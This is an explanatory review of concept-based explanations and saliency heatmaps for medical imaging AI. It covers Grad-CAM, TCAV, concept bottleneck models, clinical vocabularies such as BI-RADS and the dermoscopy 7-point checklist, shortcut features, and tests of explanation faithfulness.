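# Concept-based explanations in clinical AI and what clinicians' vocabularies leave out

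## Diagnostic image models, clinical vocabularies and explanations

A concept-based explanation describes a medical image model's prediction in words that clinicians already use, such as "atypical pigment network" for a picture of a mole or "pleural effusion" (fluid between the lung and the chest wall) for a chest X-ray. Each of these is a concept, a property of an image that a clinician can name and judge. Researchers turned to such explanations because most image models return only a score, and doctors hesitate to act on a score they cannot examine. Allen, Yawson and colleagues (2024) reviewed the field for cancer in *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*. They report that models often beat trained dermatologists at recognising melanoma in experiments, but typically lose accuracy on real-world data.

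Every concept-based method works from a list of concepts, its concept set, and nothing outside that list can appear in the explanation. The model itself works from pixels and may use anything in them that helps predict the diagnosis, whether or not it is on the list or has a name.

### From pixels to a probability

A dermoscopic image is a magnified picture of a skin lesion that a doctor takes with a handheld instrument. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained a group of melanoma classifiers that work in a fairly typical way. Each image is shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels and then enlarged to 224 by 224, the networks' input size. The network receives the image as a grid of numbers, with three colour values for each of about 50,000 pixels.

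The network passes these numbers through many layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by learned weights and combines the results. The intermediate numbers are the model's internal activations. In the last steps of ResNet-50, one of the three network designs in the study, the network averages each activation over the whole image, multiplies each average by a weight and adds up the products. The total is the logit, the model's raw score. No activation is designed to represent a blue-whitish veil or an irregular streak, so if one does track such a sign, it happened to develop that way during training.

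A logit *l* can be any number, positive or negative. A standard formula turns it into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*l*))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, and a logit of 2 gives 0.88.

The weights come from training. Rahman and colleagues used 4,518 training images, 418 of them melanomas, each with a label *y* of 1 for melanoma and 0 for anything else. For every image the training program computes a penalty, the binary cross-entropy loss:

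loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

The loss is 0.69 for a melanoma that receives a probability of 0.5, and only 0.11 for one that receives 0.9. (Because melanomas were rare, the team gave each about ten times the weight of a benign image.) The program then adjusts the model's weights to lower the total loss. The formula contains only the score and the label. It has no term for where in the image the evidence lay, or for whether a dermatologist would accept it. A feature that predicts the label in the training images therefore lowers the loss by the same amount whether it is a sign of cancer or a property of the lamp.

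The usual measure of success, AUC, does not assess what evidence a classifier uses. On test images, six of the classifiers reached an AUC of 0.870 to 0.913. An AUC of 0.87 means that the model scores a randomly chosen melanoma higher than a randomly chosen benign lesion 87% of the time; guessing would give 50%. AUC also depends on the test images. Rahman and colleagues trained six other classifiers on a different public collection. These scored 0.911 to 0.929 on images from that collection, but only 0.652 to 0.776 on test images from the collection used for the first six. Differences in patients, cameras or labelling habits could each cause such a drop, and the AUC does not show which one did.

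### Vocabularies made for agreement and action

Doctors also reduce images to a few numbers and words, but they use a clinical vocabulary, the named findings and scoring terms of their specialty.

Breast radiologists use the vocabulary of BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's (ACR) Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System. ACR (2025) released a new edition on 1 December 2025. "It helps us all speak the same language," Mary Newell, who chairs the ACR's BI-RADS committee, told the radiology news site AuntMinnie. ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) tells the radiologist to "select the term that best describes the dominant lesion feature". A mass gets one of four shapes (oval, lobulated, round, irregular), one of four margins and one of four densities, which allows 64 descriptions, not counting location and associated features. The definitions are meant to settle disputes.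 For example, a margin is "circumscribed" if at least 75% of it is sharply demarcated. The radiologist then assigns an assessment category, and each category from 1 to 5 pairs a likelihood of cancer with a next step. Category 3 means a likelihood of at most 2% and a short-interval follow-up, usually after six months. Category 4 covers likelihoods from 2% to just under 95% and calls for a tissue diagnosis.

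Pathologists examine tissue under the microscope and report a tumour's grade, which describes how much its cells and their arrangement differ from normal tissue. In breast cancer the grade usually comes from three scores of 1 to 3, for how well the tumour still forms glands, how abnormal the nuclei look and how many cells are dividing. The T category records the size or local extent of the tumour, and the N category records its spread to nearby lymph nodes. These categories help oncologists choose treatments. A slide can hold hundreds of thousands of cells, and pathologists report very little of what is visible on it.

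Dermatologists have several scoring schemes for dermoscopy. The one that matters most for image models is the 7-point checklist. *Dermoscopy of Melanoma and Non-melanoma Skin Cancers* gives its scores, and *Cancer Diagnosis Using Deep Learning* and *Dermoscopy of early melanomas* define the signs in roughly these terms:

| Criterion | Points | What the dermatologist looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Atypical pigment network | 2 | A net of lines that vary in colour, thickness and spacing |
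| Blue-whitish veil | 2 | A structureless blue area under a white haze |
| Atypical vascular pattern | 2 | Irregular dotted or linear blood vessels |
| Irregular dots and globules | 1 | Round to oval brown or black spots of uneven size and spread |
| Irregular streaks | 1 | Dark lines of uneven thickness at the lesion's edge |
| Irregular blotches | 1 | Patches of colour without regular shape or distribution |
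| Regression structures | 1 | Scar-like areas that have lost their pigment |

A total of 3 or more points to melanoma, so a blue-whitish veil with a few irregular streaks is enough. (Doctors also use a different seven-point checklist for the naked eye, which *Melanoma Skin Cancer* reproduces and which scores such things as itching and a change in size.)

According to *Automated Dermoscopy Image Analysis of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, dermatologists introduced schemes such as the dermoscopic checklist to shorten the learning time of non-experts and to make judgements more reproducible. Dermatologists know many more signs than the seven on the checklist. *The Many Roles of Dermoscopy in Melanoma Detection* adds, among others, white shiny streaks, angulated lines, prominent skin markings and rosettes, a sign whose mechanism nobody has explained. Dermatologists also do not fully agree on terms.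 *DEVO*, which proposes a standard ontology of dermoscopic terms, describes two competing terminologies, one built on metaphors such as "leaf-like" areas and the other on basic elements such as lines.

A short list of criteria can give the same description to lesions with different diagnoses. Derm7pt is a public collection of 1,011 dermoscopic images that experts have labelled for the seven criteria. Nápoles, Grau and Salgueiro (2026), in *Concept Inconsistency in Dermoscopic Concept Bottleneck Models*, grouped the images by their full set of seven labels and found that 306 of them (30%) had a set that occurs with both melanoma and non-melanoma. In one such pair, a melanoma and a seborrheic keratosis (a common harmless growth) are both labelled as having hairpin-shaped blood vessels and none of the other six criteria. The melanoma is lopsided and red, with irregular areas of bleeding, while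 the keratosis is waxy and yellow-brown. Poor labelling may explain part of the conflict, since the melanoma's pigmentation label is "absent" although pigment is plainly visible. But even careful labelling would not record lopsidedness or bleeding, because neither is among the seven criteria.

Concept sets are often even shorter than the vocabularies they are drawn from. *Concept Complement Bottleneck Model for Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis* (2024) uses all seven checklist criteria for Derm7pt, but for another skin collection it keeps only the 22 of 48 annotated concepts that appear in at least 50 images. This cutoff excludes rare concepts regardless of whether they matter to a diagnosis. *CBVLM* (2025) lists only five of the checklist criteria for Derm7pt, leaving out blood vessels and blotches.

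### Explanations added after training and explanations built in

Developers can build an explanation into a model or attach one after the model is finished. Allen and colleagues counted 26 skin-cancer papers with some form of explanation. Seventeen used images to explain predictions, and eight used concepts that dermatologists know.

Explanations added after training do not change the model. The most familiar kind is the heatmap, which marks the image regions to which an attribution method assigns the prediction. A heatmap does not show which feature within a region the model responded to. Ali, Iftikhar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification* that if a heatmap highlights the edge of a lung nodule, the model may have responded to spikes, lobes or a blurred margin. Another kind of explanation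 uses a concept activation vector (CAV), a direction in the model's internal activations that separates images with a concept from images without it. An analyst can then measure how much the model's score changes along that direction.

In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), the explanation is part of the route from image to diagnosis. *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* (Patrício, Teixeira and Neves, 2025) gives the prediction as *f*(*g*(*x*)), where *g* maps the image *x* to a list of concept scores and *f* maps those scores to the diagnosis. The 7-point checklist has the same form, with the dermatologist's visual assessment as *g* and the adding up of points as *f*. Since *f* receives only the concept scores, the explanation would seem to be complete, but the scores can carry more information than their names suggest, a problem known as leakage.

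Many models that display concepts do not keep to this route. The lung-nodule network of Ali and colleagues predicts eight properties that radiologists rate, such as margin and calcification, but computes its final logit as a sum:

*l* = *l*(latent) + *w* · *l*(concept)

The latent part comes from the network's activations and bypasses the eight properties. The weight *w* on the concept part is about 0.35 at the start of training. Ali and colleagues chose this design because a strict bottleneck can lose accuracy when the chosen concepts are noisy or insufficient. They warn against reading the concepts as a complete causal explanation. A radiologist who sees only the eight ratings could not tell this network from a strict CBM.

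### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that people often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) explains that this is because it can lead users to believe the model follows a rationale that it does not follow.

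Plausibility is much easier to test than faithfulness. In *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques*, two dermatologists graded 100 correctly classified melanomas for asymmetry, irregular borders and uneven colour, and the researchers compared the relevant areas with those highlighted by five heatmap methods. A large overlap means that the heatmap marks the places a dermatologist would look at, but the model may still be responding to something else there. Researchers can't test faithfulness with a similar comparison because nobody has an independent record of the model's reasoning. They rely on indirect tests, such as changing a feature and watching the score. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which deals with text models, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

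Concept-based explanations use the clinician's own words, which makes them seem more plausible. That is a reason to check more strictly whether they are faithful to the model.

### What a concept set can miss

A melanoma model might report seven checklist concepts with each prediction. For one lesion, it gives high scores to atypical pigment network and irregular blotches, and a dermatologist who looks at the image agrees with both. Slightly changing only the image's colour can still change the prediction. In the classifiers of Rahman and colleagues, such changes shifted the logit by 0.84 to 2.49 on average. Starting from a logit of 0, an upward shift of 0.84 raises the probability of melanoma from 0.50 to 0.70. Image colour is not one of the seven concepts, so even if all seven are correct, the dermatologist cannot learn from them why the score moved. The unexplained remainder is the part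 of a model's output that the concepts do not account for.

A concept set can be incomplete in two ways. It can lack something the task needs, as the seven criteria do in the case of the melanoma and the keratosis with identical labels. It can also lack something the model uses, as in the colour example. Adding a missing sign to the list fixes the explanation only if the model responds to that sign.

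The things a model uses that are missing from its concept set fall into three kinds, and they call for different responses.

- **Shortcuts.** A shortcut predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. Surgeons draw on the skin around lesions they mean to remove, so ink can come to stand for melanoma, and surgical markings did raise the melanoma scores of one certified network. Many shortcuts are acquisition features, traces of how someone made the image. A developer will want to remove them, because the link between ink and cancer breaks as soon as a clinic marks its lesions differently.
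- **Demographic signals.** An image can carry information about a patient's age, sex or race that no radiologist would write down as a finding. These signals are harder to judge than ink. Some diseases really are more common in some groups, so a demographic signal can improve accuracy overall while the model treats individual patients according to their group. *AI alignment in medical imaging* studies such biases with generated images that change the patient's self-reported race.
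- **Disease signs without a name.** A model may have picked up a real sign of illness that medicine has not described. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, hope that explanations will uncover signals "that aren't yet known to experts". Here the sensible response is to keep the feature, study it and name it. White shiny streaks are a simpler case, because dermatologists already have the term and someone only has to add it to the concept set.

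A dermatology classifier that reacts to a darker image could be reacting to the lesion's pigment, the surrounding skin or the colour balance of the whole image, and a list of seven checklist scores would look the same in each case. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues found that classifiers respond to darker pigment in the lesion, which dermatologists also consider suspicious, and to the image's overall colour balance, which can depend on the camera and the light. The colour of the surrounding skin also differs between patients.

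## Heatmaps and what medical products show their users

The most common kind of heatmap in the skin-cancer papers that Allen and colleagues counted was Grad-CAM, which appeared in seven of them. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, presented it as a way to explain a finished network without changing or retraining it. (Many papers call heatmaps "saliency maps".)

### How Grad-CAM works

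A convolutional network slides small learned filters across the image, layer after layer. Its last convolutional layer produces one activation map per filter, a coarse grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responded in each part of the image. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a common design, DenseNet-121, on chest X-rays of 320 by 320 pixels. Its last convolutional layer produces 1,024 activation maps of 10 by 10 cells, so each cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because its filters respond to complex features, such as parts of objects, and its maps still show roughly where those features are.

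Grad-CAM turns this stack into one heatmap for one finding, such as pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), in three steps:

1. For every cell of every activation map, compute the gradient of the finding's logit, which is the rate at which the logit rises as the activation in that cell rises. The average gradient over a map is that map's weight.
2. Multiply each activation map by its weight and add up the results, cell by cell.
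3. Set all negative totals to zero.

Let *l* be the logit, *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) the activation in row *i* and column *j* of map *k*, and *Z* the number of cells in a map. The weight αₖ and the heatmap *H* are then:

αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*l* / ∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

*H*(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*))

Finally, the program enlarges the grid to the size of the image and colours it. Selvaraju and colleagues added the third step because they wanted only evidence in favour of the chosen class, and without this step the heatmap sometimes spread to other things in the picture. The drawback is that an area that counted against cancer looks the same as one that made no difference.

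DenseNet-121, like the ResNet-50 described earlier, averages each activation map and computes the logit from the averages. For such networks, as Chapagai and colleagues show, the totals from the second step have an exact relation to the logit. If *M*(*i*, *j*) is the total in a cell, before the third step and without the constant factor 1/*Z*, then:

average of *M* over all cells = *l* − *b*

Here *b* is a constant the network adds for that finding, so the full map accounts for the whole logit except *b*. But the map divides the logit only by location, and doctors judge an image by properties, such as whether a margin is smooth or spiky.

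### Gradient methods and SHAP

Other methods assign the score to single pixels or groups of pixels. A plain gradient map shows how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. This can be close to zero for an important feature if the score has already levelled off, so a variant called integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline image, such as a black one, to the real image. SHAP measures the effect of leaving out parts of the image, using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The value for a group of pixels is the average change in score when it is added to different selections of the other groups. LIME hides random selections of image patches and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. Gradient methods are fast but need access to the inside of the network. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence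 (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) notes that methods that only alter the input also work on a vendor's closed model. However, these methods need many runs, and someone must choose what replaces the missing pixels.

### Where, but not what

All these methods highlight a location. When they highlight a nodule's border, the model may have responded to signs such as spikes or lobes, as Ali and colleagues say, or to the way the scanner produced the image. CT software builds images with a filter called a reconstruction kernel, and a sharper kernel makes every edge crisper. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) lists the kernel, the radiation dose and the timing of the contrast agent among the settings to which CT models are highly sensitive.

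Grad-CAM's second step, which adds up the maps, discards the information about what the model responded to. Suppose one filter responds to spikes and has an activation of 3 at the nodule's border and a weight of 2. Another responds to sharp edges and has an activation of 2 there and a weight of 3. Each contributes 6 to the cell. A model that relies on spikes would produce the same red rim as one that relies on sharp edges, although spikes suggest cancer and edge sharpness may come from how the image was acquired. A finer heatmap would not solve this, since both features lie on the same pixels.

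Some signals, such as a shift in the colour of the whole image, have no particular location. Suppose that such a shift added 0.84 to every cell of *M*. By the formula above, the logit would also rise by 0.84, as in the earlier example of a colour change. But programs usually rescale a heatmap before colouring it. Chapagai and colleagues, for example, stretch the colours between the 1st and the 99.5th percentile of the values. If all the values are positive, adding the same amount to each leaves such a picture unchanged, so the melanoma score could rise by that amount without any visible change in the heatmap.

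Knowing the location also helps a doctor little if people cannot see the signal there. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites evidence that models can predict race from medical images in which experts see no sign of it, and infers that such features may be common across medical imaging datasets.

### Early tests: random weights and radiologists' outlines

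In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on the model. They took networks trained to classify photographs, clothing or handwritten digits and replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. A heatmap that explains what a network has learned should change when its weights are randomised. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM did change. Guided backpropagation, a gradient variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same picture for a random network as for the trained one. Integrated gradients fell in between, with the outline of a bird still visible after the team had randomised several blocks of layers, though the signs of the values no longer matched the original.

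In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that the networks could only memorise them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image. They compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a model or training data. The maps look convincing because their outlines come from the image.

Passing these tests does not show that a heatmap is accurate, since it can depend on the model's weights and still misrepresent what they do. Failing them is not always conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the randomisation test depend on the task and the data, and that guided backpropagation passes a modified version of the test.

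Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, took the question to chest X-rays. They tested eight methods on 10,675 images for pneumothorax and 14,863 for pneumonia, and each method failed at least one of four criteria:

- **Location.** They scored how well the heat matched the areas that annotators had marked, on a scale on which 1 is perfect. For pneumothorax the best method, XRAI, reached 0.224. A network that had learned from marked areas directly reached 0.404. The average of all the marked areas in the training and validation images, which is the same blurred patch for every patient, scored 0.142 and did as well as or better than most of the methods.
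- **Random weights.** Five methods failed on pneumothorax and two on pneumonia. XRAI, the best at location, failed on both. Grad-CAM passed on both, and so did guided backpropagation, in contrast to the result of Adebayo and colleagues.
- **Repeatability.** Two networks of the same design, trained separately on the same pneumothorax images, should give similar heatmaps. Similarity ranged from 0.176 to 0.643, against 0.976 for two of the networks that had learned from marked areas.
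- **Reproducibility.** Between two different network designs, similarity was mostly lower still.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared heatmaps with radiologists at locating findings. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of findings, and a separate group of radiologists marked the most representative point of each. The researchers checked how often that point, or the hottest point of a heatmap, fell inside the outline. Grad-CAM did better overall than the six other methods, but its hit rate was on average 29.4% below that of the radiologists, and 65.9% below for lung lesions. It did worst on findings that were small, irregular in shape or present in several places.

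For support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the model had an AUC of 0.969, but the heatmap's hit rate was only 0.357. Saporta and colleagues caution that it is hard to know whether the model or the heatmap caused a miss. If a model recognises a device by some trace elsewhere in the image, a faithful heatmap should miss the device. Comparisons with radiologists' outlines therefore measure plausibility, and they are evidence about faithfulness only if the model uses what the radiologists outlined.

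### What tests from 2025 and 2026 add

Different explanation methods can highlight different parts of an image for the same prediction. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, applied LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM to one chest X-ray network and found consistently low overlap between the pixels that each ranked highest. The three methods define importance differently, so they need not agree, but a doctor who sees only one heatmap cannot tell how much of it comes from the choice of method.

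Researchers can test faithfulness more directly by removing the hottest parts of an image and measuring the model's confidence, which should fall quickly if those parts mattered. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show how much the results of this deletion test depend on the method of removal. They compared seven heatmap methods on a breast MRI model and summarised each test as the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better. When they painted patches black, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and a random order of patches scored 0.355, so the heatmap looked barely better than random. When they made the network ignore the patches instead, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random order 0.512. A likely reason is that black squares make an image unlike anything in the training data, so confidence falls quickly whichever patches are removed first. The model was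 only 57% accurate on three classes, but the problem lies in the test and could affect better models too.

A digital pathology slide is too large for a network to process at once, so many models cut it into patches, give each patch an attention weight and combine the patches into one prediction. Their heatmaps show these weights. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) points out that patches with low attention can still contribute a lot, because the network transforms the information further before producing a score. *GCE-MIL* (2026) proposes three criteria for the evidence behind a slide-level prediction (sufficiency, necessity and recoverability) and finds that existing attention-based methods fail all three.

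Even an imperfect heatmap would be useful if it looked odd whenever the model was wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on 25,554 chest X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings their two networks reported were false alarms. They measured how strongly each heatmap was concentrated in the chest, with 1 meaning no concentration. For DenseNet-121, the typical value was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct findings and false alarms. A false alarm usually comes from something in the chest that resembles disease, so the heatmap highlights a plausible area.

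The model's confidence was a better guide to its errors than the heatmaps were. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the findings that DenseNet-121 reported were false alarms. Keeping the more confident half reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred heatmaps reduced it only to 50.3%. At the training hospital, selecting by heatmap slightly increased the share of false alarms. When the team added the heatmap measure to an error detector that already used confidence, the results ruled out an improvement of more than 0.011 in AUC at any site. The measure is crude because it captures whether the heat lies in the chest, not whether it lies on the finding. No radiologists took part, so the study does not show what a trained reader could learn from the same heatmaps.

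### What authorised products display

Koios DS, an ultrasound program, displays named findings. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a breast version in July 2019. According to the record that the firm Innolitics republishes, the doctor marks a lesion in one or two views. The program then assigns it to one of four categories aligned with BI-RADS, shows a confidence level on a graphical scale, and fills in the BI-RADS descriptors for shape and orientation. The *DEVICE* entry in AccessGUDID, a US government database, lists a breast version as in commercial distribution. Later versions also cover thyroid nodules, and Innolitics lists tests of agreement on the nodules' composition, brightness, shape, margin and bright spots.

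Unlike with a heatmap, a doctor using Koios DS selects or confirms the location, and the software supplies the words. These are concepts from a clinical vocabulary, and a radiologist can check each one against the image. But the record, as reproduced by Innolitics, describes the cancer risk assessment and the set of descriptors as two outputs. Agreement on the descriptors shows that the software describes nodules correctly, but not that the risk assessment depends on those descriptions. "Irregular margin" and "high risk" could both be right even if the risk assessment came mainly from some other property of the image.

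The product's concept set also has a documented gap. Version 3.8 does not predict extra-thyroidal extension, the growth of a nodule beyond the thyroid gland. According to the Innolitics copy of the record, users should select it by hand if they see it. The concept set is therefore incomplete in the sense that it lacks something the task needs. A maker can find such a gap by comparing the program's list with the clinical lexicon, but finding out what the risk assessment uses beyond the descriptors would require experiments on the model.

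In pathology, Innani and colleagues name Paige Prostate and Ibex Galen as approved tools for detecting cancer. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* classifies ArteraAI Breast as software that analyses digital images for cancer prognosis. A product can detect cancer or give a prognosis without naming a tissue finding. In dermatology, Allen and colleagues describe a trial of Moleanalyzer pro, a commercial system from the German company FotoFinder. Dermatologists recorded their own estimate and plan for each lesion, then saw the system's result and could change their minds. Seeing the result reduced unnecessary removals of harmless moles by 19.2%, but the trial did not separate out the effect of any explanation.

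Most concept-based explanations exist only as research prototypes. They include the lung-nodule network of Ali and colleagues, a chest X-ray model that Rafferty and colleagues built with radiologists, and the systems in the eight skin-cancer papers that Allen and colleagues found. In pathology, Innani and colleagues surveyed more than 100 studies and report that researchers still make little use of concept-based methods, because expert labels for each concept are expensive and experts often disagree about them.

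## Testing whether a trained model uses a named concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method for checking experimentally whether a trained network uses a named concept, such as "irregular margin". The method doesn't require retraining the network, and the concept need not have been among its training labels.

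### How TCAV works

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a melanoma classifier uses the blue-whitish veil. The test has five steps:

1. Collect a set of images that show a veil and a set of random images. For some everyday concepts, Kim and colleagues needed only 30 examples.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one chosen layer. Each image becomes a list of numbers, or a point in a space with one dimension per activation.
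3. Fit a linear classifier, which separates the two groups of points with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the veil images.
4. For each melanoma image, compute how fast the melanoma logit rises as the activations move slightly along the CAV.
5. Report the share of melanoma images for which the logit rises.

Let *a*ᵢ be the activations at the chosen layer, *l* the logit and *v*ᵢ the components of the CAV, scaled to length 1. The sensitivity *S* of an image *x* and the TCAV score are then:

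*S*(*x*) = Σᵢ *v*ᵢ · ∂*l* / ∂*a*ᵢ

TCAV score = (melanoma images with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (all melanoma images)

In a layer with only two activations, a CAV of (0.6, 0.8) and an image with gradients of 2 and −1 would give *S* = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so the image counts as positive. If 80 of 100 melanoma images are positive, the score is 0.8. A score near 1 means the concept mostly raises the logit, a score near 0 means it mostly lowers it, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

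If the linear classifier in step 3 separates the two groups well, the layer carries information about the veil. The model may still not use that information, because later layers may discard it. Only the gradients in step 4 connect the concept to the prediction.

Any two sets of images produce some direction, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new random set each time, and keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the scores with those of CAVs fitted to random images only.

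Kim and colleagues also ran a known-answer test, in which researchers know what the model uses and check whether the explanation matches. They trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was right. Then they removed the captions. A network that still classified cabs correctly must have relied on the rest of the picture. The TCAV scores closely followed these results. Fifty people who saw heatmaps for some of the same networks correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

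The same paper includes an early medical use of the method, on a model that graded diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes) from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the signs doctors associate with that grade scored high and an unrelated sign scored low. For grade 1 (mild), a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 also scored high. The model often graded mild cases as 2, and the high score suggested a plausible cause of this error. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would want the model to give this sign less weight.

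### Concepts that nobody thought to test

TCAV can score a concept only if someone has collected images of it, so, like any other method with a fixed concept set, it misses concepts outside that set. Researchers have tried to get around this by using a program to generate candidate concepts or by testing a very long list of words.

*Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology* (Sauter, Lodde and colleagues, 2022) uses a program to propose concepts for microscope images of skin tumours. The method, automated concept-based explanation (ACE), comes from work on everyday photographs. The program cuts the images into segments of three sizes and groups segments that produce similar activations. Each group counts as a concept and receives a TCAV score.

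Sauter and colleagues planted biases to see whether ACE would reveal them. In one test, every cancer image had a small red square in the corner. The network classified all test images correctly, and one of the significant concepts for cancer was a group of red squares, which any pathologist would recognise as foreign. In another test, the melanomas came from one image collection and the other tumours from a different one, with different staining and scanners. The network again made no errors, and ACE returned a single significant concept. All its segments came from the same collection, but the team admits that this is hard to see from the segments themselves. ACE removes the need to list concepts in advance, but someone still has to recognise what each group of segments has in common, which is hardest for acquisition features such as a slight difference in stain.

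ACE can also introduce artefacts. It places each segment on a grey background, and some networks responded to the segment's outline as if it were a feature of cancer. The problem disappeared once the team trained the networks on images with random grey patches.

In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the 20,000 most common English words plus terms from dermatology. A separate network, trained to match images with text, scored how well each word fit each image, so nobody had to collect examples. They then fitted a concept activation vector (CAV) for every word and ranked the words by their average effect on the model's output.

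In one model that accepts both text and images, the word "hair" lowered the predicted chance of malignancy. The images that best matched the CAV for "hair" showed scalps, not just hair. In generated images, the model gave a lower probability of malignancy when the background was a scalp than when it was plain skin. The CAVs for "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (small bleeds in the skin) responded to surgical ink. A CAV's name comes from the labels used to fit it and may not match what the model responds to. Janizek and colleagues therefore describe their method as a source of hypotheses for people to check.

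In known-answer tests, they trained models on simple shapes so that one feature counted against a label, then tested them on images in which that feature appeared with the label. The ranking got the direction of the effect right in 92% of cases, compared with 18% for a method that only correlates image content with the model's output. The ranking did not work for position, such as left or right, which a heatmap shows well.

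### Concepts that occur together

Many clinical signs occur together, and a CAV fitted to one of them can pick up another. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) gives a simple example, in which a network was trained to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones in pictures where the bars were red or green. Even when colour and orientation nearly always went together in the data, the network learned to ignore colour, and recolouring the bars had no average effect on its output. But the TCAV score for colour was 1.0, the highest possible.

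The paper proposes measuring the effect of changing the concept itself. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) gives the formula, in which *f* is the model's output and "do" means that someone sets the concept *c* to present (1) or absent (0) and leaves the rest alone:

effect of *c* = average of *f*(*x* | do(*c* = 1)) − average of *f*(*x* | do(*c* = 0))

Nicolson and colleagues found the same problem in a network that recognised striped triangles. The class depended only on stripes and shape, and the network classified every striped triangle in the test set correctly. "Red" still received a high score when triangles were the only red shapes in the training images.

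Nicolson and colleagues then tried TCAV on a melanoma classifier, with expert-labelled images from Derm7pt as examples. Atypical and irregular signs had high scores for melanoma, and many scores agreed across layers, but the linear classifiers behind them were poor. With random images as the comparison set, they separated the clinical signs with only 50–65% accuracy, close to guessing. Comparing against images that lacked the sign raised accuracy to 60–75%, but the CAV for "regular vascular structures" was then most similar to the one for its opposite, "irregular vascular structures". They concluded that neither set of clinical CAVs could give meaningful scores. The linear classifiers for rulers and dark corners reached 80–90%, but the score for rulers indicated a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at another.

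The high scores for irregular signs matched medical knowledge, so a dermatologist would have had no reason to doubt them. Agreement with clinical expectations is a weak check on a TCAV result for the same reason it is a weak check on a heatmap.

### Changing one sign at a time in generated images

Changing only the pigment network in a picture of a mole is harder than recolouring a bar. In November 2026, Rahman and colleagues, who trained the melanoma classifiers described earlier, tried to do it with a diffusion model, a network that generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. At each step, the model receives seven numbers between 0 and 1, one for each sign on the 7-point checklist. The team calls these numbers knobs.

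To measure the effect of a sign, the researchers generated one image with that sign's control set to 0 and another with it set to 1, then recorded the change in the melanoma logit. They kept the starting noise, the target colour and the other six controls the same. They repeated this from four baselines. Two used the concept scores of real benign lesions and real melanomas, and the other two were artificial prototypes. The main results are averages over the two realistic baselines.

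The generator's training images had no expert labels for the seven signs, so a concept bottleneck model trained on Derm7pt labeled the images. A second concept model, trained separately on the same collection, was then used to test the knobs. The knobs for pigment network, vascular structures, regression structures and pigmentation (the checklist's "blotches") each raised the score for their own sign more than any other knob did. The other three, for veil, streaks, and dots and globules, failed this test.

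Even the four better knobs had side effects. The pigmentation knob raised the pigmentation score by 3.2 standard deviations and the veil score by 7.2. The effect of turning up this knob therefore combines the effects of everything it changes and can't be attributed to pigmentation alone.

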